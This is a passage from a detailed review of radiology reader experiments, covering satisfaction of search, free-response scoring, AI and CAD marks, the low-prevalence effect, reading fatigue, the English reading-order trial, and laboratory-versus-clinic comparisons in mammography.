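Cain's method gives a larger effect because it excludes the trials in which the observer found the pale T first. Those trials were all successes, and in many of them the pale T happened to be easy to spot. Adamo's method corrects for some displays being easier than others, but not for luck, such as where the observer happened to look first.

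Becker and colleagues avoid this by working out how often people should find the pale T second if finding one target had no effect on the other. Take 200 invented trials that each contain both targets:

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Found the dark T, then the pale T | 72 |
| Found the pale T, then the dark T | 18 |
| Found only the dark T | 72 |
| Found only the pale T | 30 |
| Found neither | 8 |

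The observer found the dark T first, or found only the dark T, in 144 trials. The observer went on to find the pale T in 72 of these, an observed rate of 50%.

The expected rate needs three numbers. P(A), the share of trials in which the observer found the pale T at all, is 120/200 = 0.60. P(B), the same share for the dark T, is 162/200 = 0.81. And q, the share of the trials with both Ts found in which the pale one came second, is 72/90 = 0.80. Then:

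expected rate = P(A)P(B)q / [P(A)P(B)q + P(B)(1 − P(A))] = 0.389/(0.389 + 0.324) = 54.5%

The numerator is the chance of finding the dark T and then the pale one, if the two detections are independent. The extra term in the denominator is the chance of finding only the dark one. The effect is the difference between 54.5% and 50%, or 4.5 percentage points.

Suppose that this observer finds the pale T in 65% of trials when it is alone. Cain's method would compare 65% with 50% and give an effect of 15 points, more than three times as large. Fleck's method would use all 162 trials in which the observer found the dark T. The observer found the pale T in 56% of those trials, so the effect would be about 9 points.

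Becker's method is the best of the four for testing whether finding one target interferes with finding the next. It is less suited to judging single-target experiments, because it never uses the single-target trials. In the example, the observer found the pale T 65% of the time when it was alone and 60% of the time when there was also a dark one, regardless of order. Anyone applying a single-target sensitivity to patients with two abnormalities would need to know that 5-point drop. It would include any harm from what Adamo and colleagues call "mere presence", where a second target interferes even if the observer doesn't find it first. Berbaum's paired design measures this overall drop, since it ignores the order in which readers find abnormalities.

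Even the instructions can change the measured effect by changing the baseline, which is how well people do with one target. In *Great expectations*, two groups received slightly different instructions. They found both targets in 56% and 53% of the two-target trials, which was not a significant difference, but the measured effect did differ between the groups.

### Radiologists and students searching simulated mammograms

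*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* tested 34 radiologists and trainees with breast imaging experience, recruited at a conference, and 42 students. Each person searched 52 simulated images for up to two lesions (masses or single calcifications) per image. Every image with two lesions had two otherwise identical versions, each with one lesion removed.

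Radiologists and students found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of second lesions after finding a first. The drop was about the same for both groups.

The 22.6-point drop in detection probably overstates how much the first lesion interfered. Suppose every lesion had a 52.2% chance of detection and finding one had no influence on finding the other. A reader would then find at least one lesion in 77% of the two-lesion images and both in 27%. Among the images where the reader found at least one, the reader would find both only 35% of the time (27/77), so about 17 of the 22.6 points would appear without any interference. The lesions surely differed in difficulty, and in that case matching the images removes some of this artefact, so it accounts for less of the drop than this calculation suggests. But the drop is still not a good estimate of how many more lesions a radiologist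 would miss in a woman with two.

After finding a first lesion, students found 37% of second lesions of the same type but only 19% of those of the other type, while radiologists found 29% and 30% respectively. The researchers suggest that radiologists switch more readily between masses and calcifications because they know the two can occur together. Both groups were faster to find a second lesion of the same type, which suggests that the first lesion primed the radiologists too, without causing them to miss more lesions.

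An experiment with students alone would therefore have got the size of the overall effect about right but given a misleading account of its cause. That conclusion depends on the images being a fair test of radiologists' skill, and there is reason to doubt that they were. The radiologists were faster than the students, but they found no more lesions, and their false-positive rate was not significantly lower. They made false clicks on more than half of the images. They couldn't zoom or adjust the contrast, and 45 of the 52 images contained a lesion. The researchers think radiologists might do better than students on real mammograms.

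### Scoring cases with several lesions

An AUC based on one rating per case can't show whether a reader missed further lesions in a case they correctly called abnormal. Suppose ten patients have three lesions each. One reader finds all 30, and another finds one in each patient and stops. Both call all ten patients abnormal, and if their confidence ratings match on every case, they get the same AUC, although the second reader missed 20 lesions.

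The localization ROC (LROC) curve allows only one location per case, so it suits single-target designs. When cases can contain several lesions, researchers use the free-response ROC (FROC) method, in which readers mark as many spots as they like and rate each one. A mark close enough to a lesion counts as a detection, and any other mark counts as false. The FROC curve plots the share of lesions detected against the average number of false marks per case as the reader's criterion becomes more lenient.

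A reader can make any number of false marks, so an FROC curve has no fixed right-hand end and the area under it is hard to interpret. The horizontal axis of the alternative free-response (AFROC) curve is instead the share of cases with at least one false mark, which can't exceed 1. A common summary score is the chance that a lesion gets a higher rating than the most suspicious false mark on a normal case. Unmarked lesions get the lowest possible rating.

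*Pulmonary Nodules on Multi Detector* used 20 CT scans containing 195 nodules, almost ten per scan on average. Deciding whether such a scan contains any nodule is a very different task from finding all of them. On the AFROC scale, the three readers scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.36, and the detection software scored 0.54.

Some recent AI studies report results both for whole cases and for individual fractures. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 959 patients, of whom 405 had a total of 567 fractures. Radiologists who could consult AI had a sensitivity of 95.1% per patient but only 90.0% per fracture, so they missed about 20 patients with fractures and about 57 fractures. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI increased agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74 on whole examinations, but only from 0.53 to 0.66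 on individual fractures. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but here too the benefit looks larger when readings are scored without regard to which fracture the reader meant.

A trial's main outcome can also hide missed abnormalities. The protocol in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* counts a physician as successful if they correctly identify any one of five findings, so a physician who reports an enlarged heart but misses a collapsed lung would count as successful. The researchers also plan to report each finding separately, and those secondary results will be more informative about patients with several abnormalities.

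In free-response scoring, a patient with ten lesions counts ten times as much as a patient with one unless researchers weight the lesions, even though finding the tenth may not change the treatment. Researchers also can't tell from a lesion-level score whether one lesion caused the reader to miss another, so they still need a paired design to test for that.

### Do AI marks make these misses more or less common?

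If a radiologist tends to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, software that points out the first could make such misses more common, or it could reduce them by saving the radiologist the effort of finding the first. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, using simulated marks that were always right. Sixteen readers saw 57 chest radiographs with and without an added nodule, and a mark pointed to the nodule whenever there was one. Readers had to accept or reject the mark before describing anything else.

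The marks helped readers report more nodules than in an earlier experiment without marks (49 compared with 43). Readers still detected other abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present, with the AUC falling from 0.68 to 0.65. This drop was no larger than before, so the marks did not clearly worsen the effect. Readers seemed to adopt a stricter criterion for reporting other abnormalities than in the earlier studies (p = 0.052), and the researchers suspect that readers searched less for these abnormalities.

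In the CT experiment by Schartz and colleagues, readers also returned for a session with simulated marks on the nodules. They detected nodules sooner and much more accurately, and they were no worse at finding the other abnormalities. Because nodule detection had been poor when readers searched for everything, Schartz and colleagues argue that marks may help more in ordinary reading than in experiments where readers look only for nodules. If they are right, a single-target experiment can both underestimate the benefit of AI marks and overestimate how well radiologists do without them.

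Both experiments used imaginary software that marked only nodules. Many current products mark several kinds of finding, so they could in principle keep a reader from missing a second abnormality by marking it too. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, one young radiologist reported 406 findings alone and 449 with AI, and another reported 452 alone and 502 with AI. A senior radiologist reported 600 on the same images, and the AI marked 730. The young radiologists evidently did not accept all of the AI's marks. Some of the reported findings may have been wrong, so these counts don't show how many real abnormalities the AI helped them find.

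The trauma study gives a more direct reason not to assume that marking an abnormality prevents a radiologist from missing it. Radiologists using the AI missed 57 fractures that it detected. They could choose how to use the software, and the results don't separate second fractures from first ones.

Eye tracking could show whether marks narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs with and without simulated CAD boxes. On radiographs with a correctly marked nodule, readers looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes and then looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast and were more accurate.

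The result for chest radiographs is encouraging, because a reader who covers more of the lung has more chance of finding a second abnormality. But all three radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so the order of the sessions could explain some of the difference. They were told to assess only the lungs, and no radiograph had more than one nodule or mass. Like Klein and colleagues' experiment, the study therefore shows only where people look after a box has led them to a target in images with no second target to find.

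*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a hypothetical case of the kind that such studies leave out. An AI system flags a suspicious mass in one breast, and the radiologist agrees, stops searching, and misses a small cluster of microcalcifications in the other breast. To learn how often this happens, researchers could repeat Berbaum's design with current software. Radiologists would read each case with and without the mass and with and without the AI, and the researchers would compare how often the microcalcifications were reported.

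## Experiments on rare disease, expectation and long reading sessions

Unlike most people in laboratory experiments, a radiologist in breast screening rarely sees or expects disease, and may read for a long time before any appears. Researchers can study these conditions separately by changing the actual prevalence, changing only what they tell readers about it, or keeping both constant and following readers through a session.

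### Missing targets that rarely appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in greyscale displays of overlapping, see-through objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, found the same effect when 24 people with no background in radiology searched real mammograms for a cancer whose appearance they already knew.

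Part of the effect is habit, since someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again by mistake. But the effect remains when researchers let people correct such slips or make them wait before answering. When targets are rare, people also seem to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before calling something a target. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites eye-tracking work in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target at all.

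Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by a very large margin, 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. This doesn't rule out that people were stopping the search early, which can lower hits and false alarms together, as a stricter criterion does.

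The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The most relevant finding for radiology is that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. Radiologists seldom find out straight away, and for many patients they never do. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which experts and novices looked for cancerous white blood cells. Both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when such cells were rare, but only when they received feedback. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect of rarity in the clinic. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because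 Evans and colleagues also found more misses at low prevalence when they inserted known cancers into a clinic's normal work.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, which is more than in screening. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that trend continued, lowering prevalence from 3% to 0.7% would add only about a tenth of a standard deviation. But very few experiments have tested prevalences below 1%, so nobody has properly checked this.

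Researchers have also tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect by changing what people expect. Wolfe's group inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback into long stretches with few targets. People became more willing to report targets, and stayed that way when targets became rare again. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their errors can help too. But in the laboratory study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra cases with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read every case.

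### How the AUC can stay the same while misses rise

The results with radiologists are less consistent. Gur and colleagues (2003) tested them on chest images with several kinds of abnormality, including nodules and rib fractures, at prevalences from 2% to 28%, and found no significant change in AUC. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalysed the same data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

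Both findings can be true because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, while the experiment with the tools counted misses. Suppose a radiologist rates cases from 0 to 100 and recalls every patient rated above 50. Normal cases average 30 and abnormal cases average 60, both with a standard deviation of 15. The radiologist then recalls 75% of the abnormal cases and 9% of the normal ones. If disease becomes rare and the radiologist rates every case 10 points lower, the order of the cases doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 50% and the false alarm rate falls to 2%.

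However, the AUC may not always be stable. A reader at 2% prevalence sees few abnormal cases, so a modest change in the AUC would be hard to detect. The 2003 experiment also only tested prevalence up to 28%, while many laboratory studies use 50%. Egglin and Feinstein compared prevalences of 20% and 60% when radiologists looked for blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Detection was lower at 20%, and the AUC also differed significantly.

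### Telling radiologists how much disease to expect

When researchers change the actual prevalence, they also change the cases that readers see. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, avoided this by using the same images and changing only what they told readers about how many were abnormal. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays twice, looking for lung nodules. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal. The researchers told one group that there were 9 abnormal images for one reading and 15 for the other. They told a second group 15 and 22, and gave the third group the correct number for one reading and no number for the other.

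Expecting more disease made the radiologists look longer at each image and move their eyes to more places, but it made no significant difference to the ROC results.

Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, changed expectations through the patient's history instead. Thirty-three radiologists read 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which contained a single nodule. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions: the patients had a history of cancer, the patients were applying for a visa, or no history was given. Specificity was lower with the cancer history than with the visa application (p = 0.02), and nothing else differed significantly.

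Much of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from their measures. One seems to show that expectation does not affect accuracy and the other that it causes false alarms, but a change of criterion alters specificity without altering the AUC. Littlefair and Mello-Thoms also calculated a free-response score, which is similar to the AUC in this respect, and it did not change significantly either. *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists' behavior?*, a later analysis of the 22 radiologists, found that in one of the three groups, ratings of normal images rose when the radiologists expected more disease (p = 0.038). This brings the two results closer, because with a fixed cut-off for recall, higher ratings of normal images mean more false alarms.

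Neither of these shifts is well established. Littlefair and Mello-Thoms compared three pairs of conditions on three measures. If those nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or less about one time in six. A history of cancer is also a good reason to suspect a nodule in that particular patient, as well as a hint about prevalence, so a radiologist who becomes more willing to recall such patients may be right to do so.

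Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, found little effect of expectation in a different kind of image, videos that travel through the colon. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched ten videos, five of which showed a polyp. They watched the same ten three times without knowing they were the same, and each time the researchers told them that the videos came from a population with a different prevalence. The trainees identified 71% of the polyps when they expected a prevalence of 20%, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%. The drop at 20% was significant, but detection should not have fallen at 80% if expectation were the cause. Two difficult polyps probably account for most of the differences.

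The trainees' eyes reached the polyp in about half a second, whatever they expected. But each video ran for 30 seconds at a fixed speed, so they could not finish early. When radiologists read chest X-rays at their own pace, reading time was among the measures that changed with expectation.

Telling people that disease is rare may also be a poor substitute for actual rarity. A trainee told to expect polyps in 20% of videos who keeps seeing them in half may stop believing the number. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations formed from experience affect search differently from those given by instructions. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, also distinguish expecting a target from having seen it recently. A false statement about prevalence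 does not change what people have recently seen. Screening radiologists have years of experience with rare disease, so the weak effects of a few minutes' instruction are poor evidence about how rarity affects them.

### AI marks when cancers are rare

If readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, software that marks suspicious spots could help more in the clinic than in an experiment where half the cases are abnormal. But readers may also come to depend on the marks and miss cancers the software does not mark. Klein and colleagues could not separate these two effects because they pooled marked and unmarked targets.

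Kunar and colleagues separated them and found evidence of this over-reliance. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed a large share when the mark was wrong. In three further experiments, people looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign. Correct marks again reduced misses, while wrong ones increased misses and false alarms. The researchers no longer found a low-prevalence effect in this harder search when the marks were in use, so the average result can look reassuring even though people do badly when the software fails.

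Kunar then tested whether it matters when the software's boxes appear. Two experiments, each with 20 untrained people, compared boxes that appeared with the image to boxes that appeared after a first answer. Each condition had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a mass. The box was on the mass in 60 of these, in the wrong place in 20, and missing in 20. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

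| | Masses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: boxes with the image | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: boxes only on request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: boxes with the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: boxes always shown after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

When the boxes were optional, people asked for them in only 34% of cases. This kept false alarms down but meant that people often went without a correct mark. Hupse and colleagues had found marks on request more effective, but they used a set with many cancers. Kunar suggests that the difference in prevalence and how often people asked for the marks may explain the disagreement.

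Kunar recommends that readers always answer first and then see the marks, which is the order US regulators required for CAD in mammography at the time. However, the results favour that order only when the box was in the wrong place, where people who answered first missed fewer masses. When the box was on the mass, they missed more (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. When a mass had no box, the order made no significant difference. Showing the marks from the start could be better if software is right more often than it was in this experiment.

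Some of the apparent benefit may not be real detection either. People answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who trusted a box on healthy tissue scored a hit if the breast had a mass elsewhere. Kunar acknowledges this problem. The second look took about half a second on average, which leaves little time for a new search. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ overall between the two orders. Asking people to click on the mass would show how many of the extra hits were genuine.

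Neither experiment had a condition without software, so the results can't show whether either order is better than unaided reading. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew that marks would follow. Radiologists might do this too, though probably to a lesser extent than Kunar's participants, whose first answers in the second experiment took little more than a second.

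### Decline over a reading session

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer signals as a half-hour session went on. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement and have since found it in many repetitive tasks. Prevalence could also change how readers judge cases during a session, because they learn what to expect. After ten normal cases, they may need stronger evidence to call any of the next ten abnormal.

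Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues looked for such changes in six earlier studies of enriched sets (*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, 2014). They combined two similar mammography studies, which left five datasets. All the readers were qualified to read the images. The table shows the estimated change from the start to the end of a session, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

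| Task | Cases per session | Sensitivity (points) | Specificity (points) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules on chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 | Not recorded |
| Nodules on chest CT | 100 | −41* | +3 | −9%* |
| Fractures on bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* | −18%* |
| Cancer on mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 | −23%* |
| Cancer on mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* | −16%* |

Readers sped up in every study that recorded time. In the three longest sessions, they either missed more abnormalities or called fewer normal cases abnormal. The readers of 27 mammograms missed fewer abnormalities and also called fewer normal cases abnormal, possibly because they were still warming up.

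The CT result is dramatic, but that experiment was unusually demanding because the slices moved at a fixed speed and time was limited. Both conditions tend to make a vigilance decrement worse. Four of the five datasets also used only a few case orders. If harder cases came late in those orders, performance would seem to decline even if the readers stayed equally alert. The researchers warn that none of the studies was designed for this question, that they chose the studies because they had the raw data, and that they did not correct for multiple tests.

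These results don't settle what to expect in the clinic. Vigilance and prevalence theories both predict a larger change when disease is rarer, so the decline should be stronger in screening than in these sets, where at least 41% of cases were abnormal. But if the readers were only getting used to an artificial test, we could infer little about routine work from their results.

### The reading-order trial in English breast screening

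In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40 women. If both read a batch in the same order, a vigilance decrement (a decline in alertness over time) would leave both least alert for the same women at the end. If one reader starts from the other end, the decrement should do less harm, because the reader who sees those women first is still fresh and can catch anything the other misses.

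Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, compared having two readers go through a batch in the same order with having them go through it in opposite orders. The study included 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to the same order or opposite orders. Both readers went backwards through some of the same-order batches, so that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

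| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Cases where the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Changing the reading order made no detectable difference in the trial. Three years of records from eight centres had suggested that reading in opposite orders would find one more cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), but the trial was large enough for its confidence interval to exclude a gain of that size.

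The researchers also measured whether the first reader's results changed over the course of each batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048), but the recall rate fell from 6.4% of women at the start to 4.6% at the 40th case. This fall was smaller after they adjusted for age and earlier screening, so part of it came from differences between the women.

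The first readers therefore recalled fewer healthy women as they went on, with no clear drop in the number of cancers they found. They could have become better at telling healthy women from those with cancer, but a stricter criterion for recall could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose a reader starts with a sensitivity of 87% and 1% of the women have cancer. Under the bell-curve model, a criterion strict enough to lower recalls from 6.4% to 4.6% would lower sensitivity to about 83%, so the reader would find about 5% fewer cancers. The interval for the odds ratio includes a loss of that size. The trial's results make a large decline like the one in the CT experiment very unlikely, but they are consistent with the small decline that a stricter criterion would cause.

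Short batches are a weak explanation on their own for the lack of a bigger decline. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes and a vigilance decrement is usually complete after 25 to 35, so much of the decline should already have appeared. The readers were also experienced, since they had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, unlike a brief radar signal. The researchers did not record breaks or fatigue, so they can't tell whether readers avoided a bigger decline by resting. They also suggest that incentives may differ between clinical practice and experiments, and cite Hancock's argument that laboratory conditions create the vigilance decrement.

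Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit of reversing the order. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the other 16, where the system hid it. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would dilute an effect but not remove it. Readers also differ in what they find suspicious. Two readers who are both more willing to recall women at the start of a batch may pick different women, so having them start at opposite ends might not change the total.

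Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had not yet analysed the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which both readers would have missed. They doubted that these cancers would reveal a decline, because cancer detection had stayed level through the batch.

The trial contradicts a prediction from radar watching and other long, monotonous tasks more than it contradicts the laboratory studies of mammography. Readers of the enriched sets of 27 and 50 mammograms, the closest to the English batches in length and image type, also showed no significant loss of sensitivity. The large losses came from sessions of 100 chest images, and this trial did not test whether radiologists would miss more towards the end of such a session.

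## The same images read in the laboratory and in the clinic

The experiments described so far each changed one feature of clinical reading, such as the prevalence of disease or the number of abnormalities in a case. Researchers can also compare the two settings directly by having radiologists read, in a study, mammograms that radiologists have already read in the clinic. If only the setting differs, any difference in performance is the laboratory effect. Four studies have come close to this design, and they disagree about whether radiologists read better in the clinic or in the laboratory.

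### Four comparisons

*Assessing mammographers' accuracy* (Rutter and Taplin, 2000) tested 27 mammographers, nearly everyone who read mammograms at one US health maintenance organisation. All of them read the same 113 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The study compared their results with their clinical records from 1990 to 1994, which covered an average of 1,890 mammograms per reader, 15 of them with cancer. This is the loosest of the four comparisons because the images in the two settings were different.

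The mammographers were more accurate in the clinic, where the odds of a positive call were about 78 times as high for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it, compared with about 25 times in the test. Rutter and Taplin expected a gap because they had made the test harder than ordinary work. The clinical results also had an advantage because they recorded the reader's final decision after any extra views or ultrasound.

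In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists re-read in the laboratory screening mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with a shared set that was new to all of them. On average the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) gave ten experienced readers in Australia 200 mammograms each, all from the reader's own past five years of screening. The software and the response options were the same as in the clinic. Five readers went through their set twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory that imitated it. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. The researchers scored the readings with a measure that is similar to the AUC and treats each breast separately.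 In four of the 15 comparisons with the clinic, the reader did significantly better in the study. The other 11 showed no significant change.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Because the cases arrived over nine months, the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The cases had invented names, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as unusual. One radiologist read each case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30%.

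| | Readers | How the researchers chose the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | Test set sampled by cancer status and by the original reading; different images in the clinic | More accurate in the clinic; almost no correlation between accuracy in the two settings (−0.025) |
| Gur and colleagues (2008) | 9 | Enriched sets, partly from each reader's own clinical work | Better and less varied in the clinic |
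| Soh and colleagues (2013) | 10 | Each reader's own cases, with fixed numbers of correct and incorrect decisions | Tended to score higher in the study; agreement with the clinic W = 0.69 to 0.73, against 0.77 for repeat reading |
| Evans and colleagues | 14 in the clinic, 6 in the laboratory | 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, chosen without using either set of readings | Misses 30% in the clinic, 12% in the laboratory; false positives 20% and 27% |

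The W in the table is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures how similarly two or more sets of ratings rank the same cases. Identical rankings give a W of 1, but with only two sets of ratings, unrelated rankings give about 0.5 rather than 0, so the figures make the agreement look stronger than it is. The agreement between clinic and study was roughly 0.44 to 0.46 with earlier mammograms and 0.38 without them on the more familiar scale of rank correlation, where unrelated ratings score 0.

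The figure for repeat reading comes from five other readers who read one of the sets twice under identical laboratory conditions. Their W of 0.77 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.54. Experienced readers often reach a different decision about the same mammogram even when nothing changes. This inconsistency makes the choice of cases very important.

### Choosing cases by how the reader first read them

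Soh and colleagues designed each reader's set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, but misses were so rare that five sets had fewer than ten. They also included 20 healthy women whom the reader had recalled and 160 whom the reader had correctly sent back to routine screening. In a set with ten cancers caught and ten missed, the reader's clinical sensitivity is 50% by design, regardless of skill.

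Re-reading should then raise sensitivity even if the laboratory has no effect. Suppose a reader sees 700 easy cancers and 300 hard ones. The reader finds an easy one 95% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, so overall sensitivity is about 82%.

| | Caught at the first reading | Missed at the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 665 | 35 |
| Hard cancers | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of finding one on re-reading | 87% | 59% |

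Most of the missed cancers are hard, but the reader still has a better than even chance of finding them next time. In a set with ten cancers from each column, the reader would on average find 14.5 of the 20. Sensitivity would rise from 50% to 73% with no change in the reader, the images or the surroundings. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an unusual result to give a more usual one when measured again.

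The five readers who provided the figure for repeat reading had a median sensitivity of 70% both times they read a set with exactly the intended mix, although the original reader had caught half of the cancers. They had no part in the decisions that determined which cases went into the set, so their sensitivity could still be close to an ordinary value.

Soh and colleagues consider several reasons for the higher sensitivity, including greater experience and a more lenient criterion in the laboratory, but they don't consider how the cases were selected. They doubt that the criterion changed because specificity hardly changed. But selection probably affected specificity too. Recalled women made up 11% of the healthy women in each set, while Australian standards aim for recall rates of at most 10% at a first screen and 5% later. Because false alarms were over-represented, a reader who had not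 changed should have recalled fewer healthy women the next time. A more lenient criterion could have cancelled out that improvement. The five outside readers had a median specificity of 82%, compared with at least 89% for the original reader's decisions on the selected cases, which also suggests more lenient reading in the laboratory.

The same effect appears in two other studies. Rutter and Taplin chose their test cases partly by how the original radiologist had read them, so the original readings caught only 67% of the cancers. All 27 mammographers did better, with sensitivities from 70% to 90%. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counted a request for extra views as a positive call.

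Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared test readings by 83 US radiologists with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, mostly by other radiologists. Sensitivity was about the same, but specificity was 62–69% in the tests and only 47–62% in the clinic. The 83 radiologists averaged 91% specificity in their own practice, so the test sets must have included an unusually large share of mammograms from healthy women whom the original reader had recalled. Other readers would be expected to recall fewer of these women, which would raise specificity. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest instead that digitising the films made harmless spots less noticeable, which could also be true.

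In the 2008 study by Gur and colleagues, selection could have worked in the opposite direction. If a set contained only cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic, clinical sensitivity would be 100% and re-reading could only lower it, to 87% in the invented example. Selection does not bias the comparison of sensitivity only if the share of caught cancers in the set matches the reader's usual sensitivity. The better performance in the clinic is therefore good evidence of a laboratory effect only if the sets had about the reader's usual mix of correct and incorrect decisions, for healthy women as well as those with cancer.

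The finding that radiologists differed less in the clinic than in the laboratory needs the same check. If every reader's set contains the same numbers of caught and missed cancers, all the readers have the same clinical sensitivity by design, and re-reading can only increase the variation between them. The shared set has a different problem, because other people, not the nine radiologists, made the clinical decisions on it.

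Soh and colleagues report that the radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which is a simpler explanation for the advantage in the clinic. These results and the Australian ones can therefore both be correct, but we can learn little from them about how the setting itself affects a reader.

### Why the radiologists missed more in the clinic

Selection of this kind can't explain Evans and colleagues' result, because they compared two new sets of readings of the same 100 cases and didn't use the original readings. Screening had found some of the cancers. Others were visible in hindsight on mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal.

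These rates give a d′ and a criterion for each setting. Let z be the function that turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here c is the criterion measured from the midpoint between the curves for normal and abnormal cases. A negative value means the reader leans towards recall, and a positive value means the reader leans against it.

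| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic, which fits the experiments on rare targets, but this alone doesn't explain all the additional misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 while false positives fell from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The rest of the increase would have to come from poorer detection in the clinic, or from chance.

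Chance is a serious possible explanation, because the clinical figures rest on a single reading of each case. Treating the readings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.0 for the fall in d′ and about 0.15 to 0.73 for the shift in criterion. These intervals are rough, because the six laboratory readers all saw the same cases. Even so, the evidence for a stricter criterion is much better than the evidence that radiologists were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

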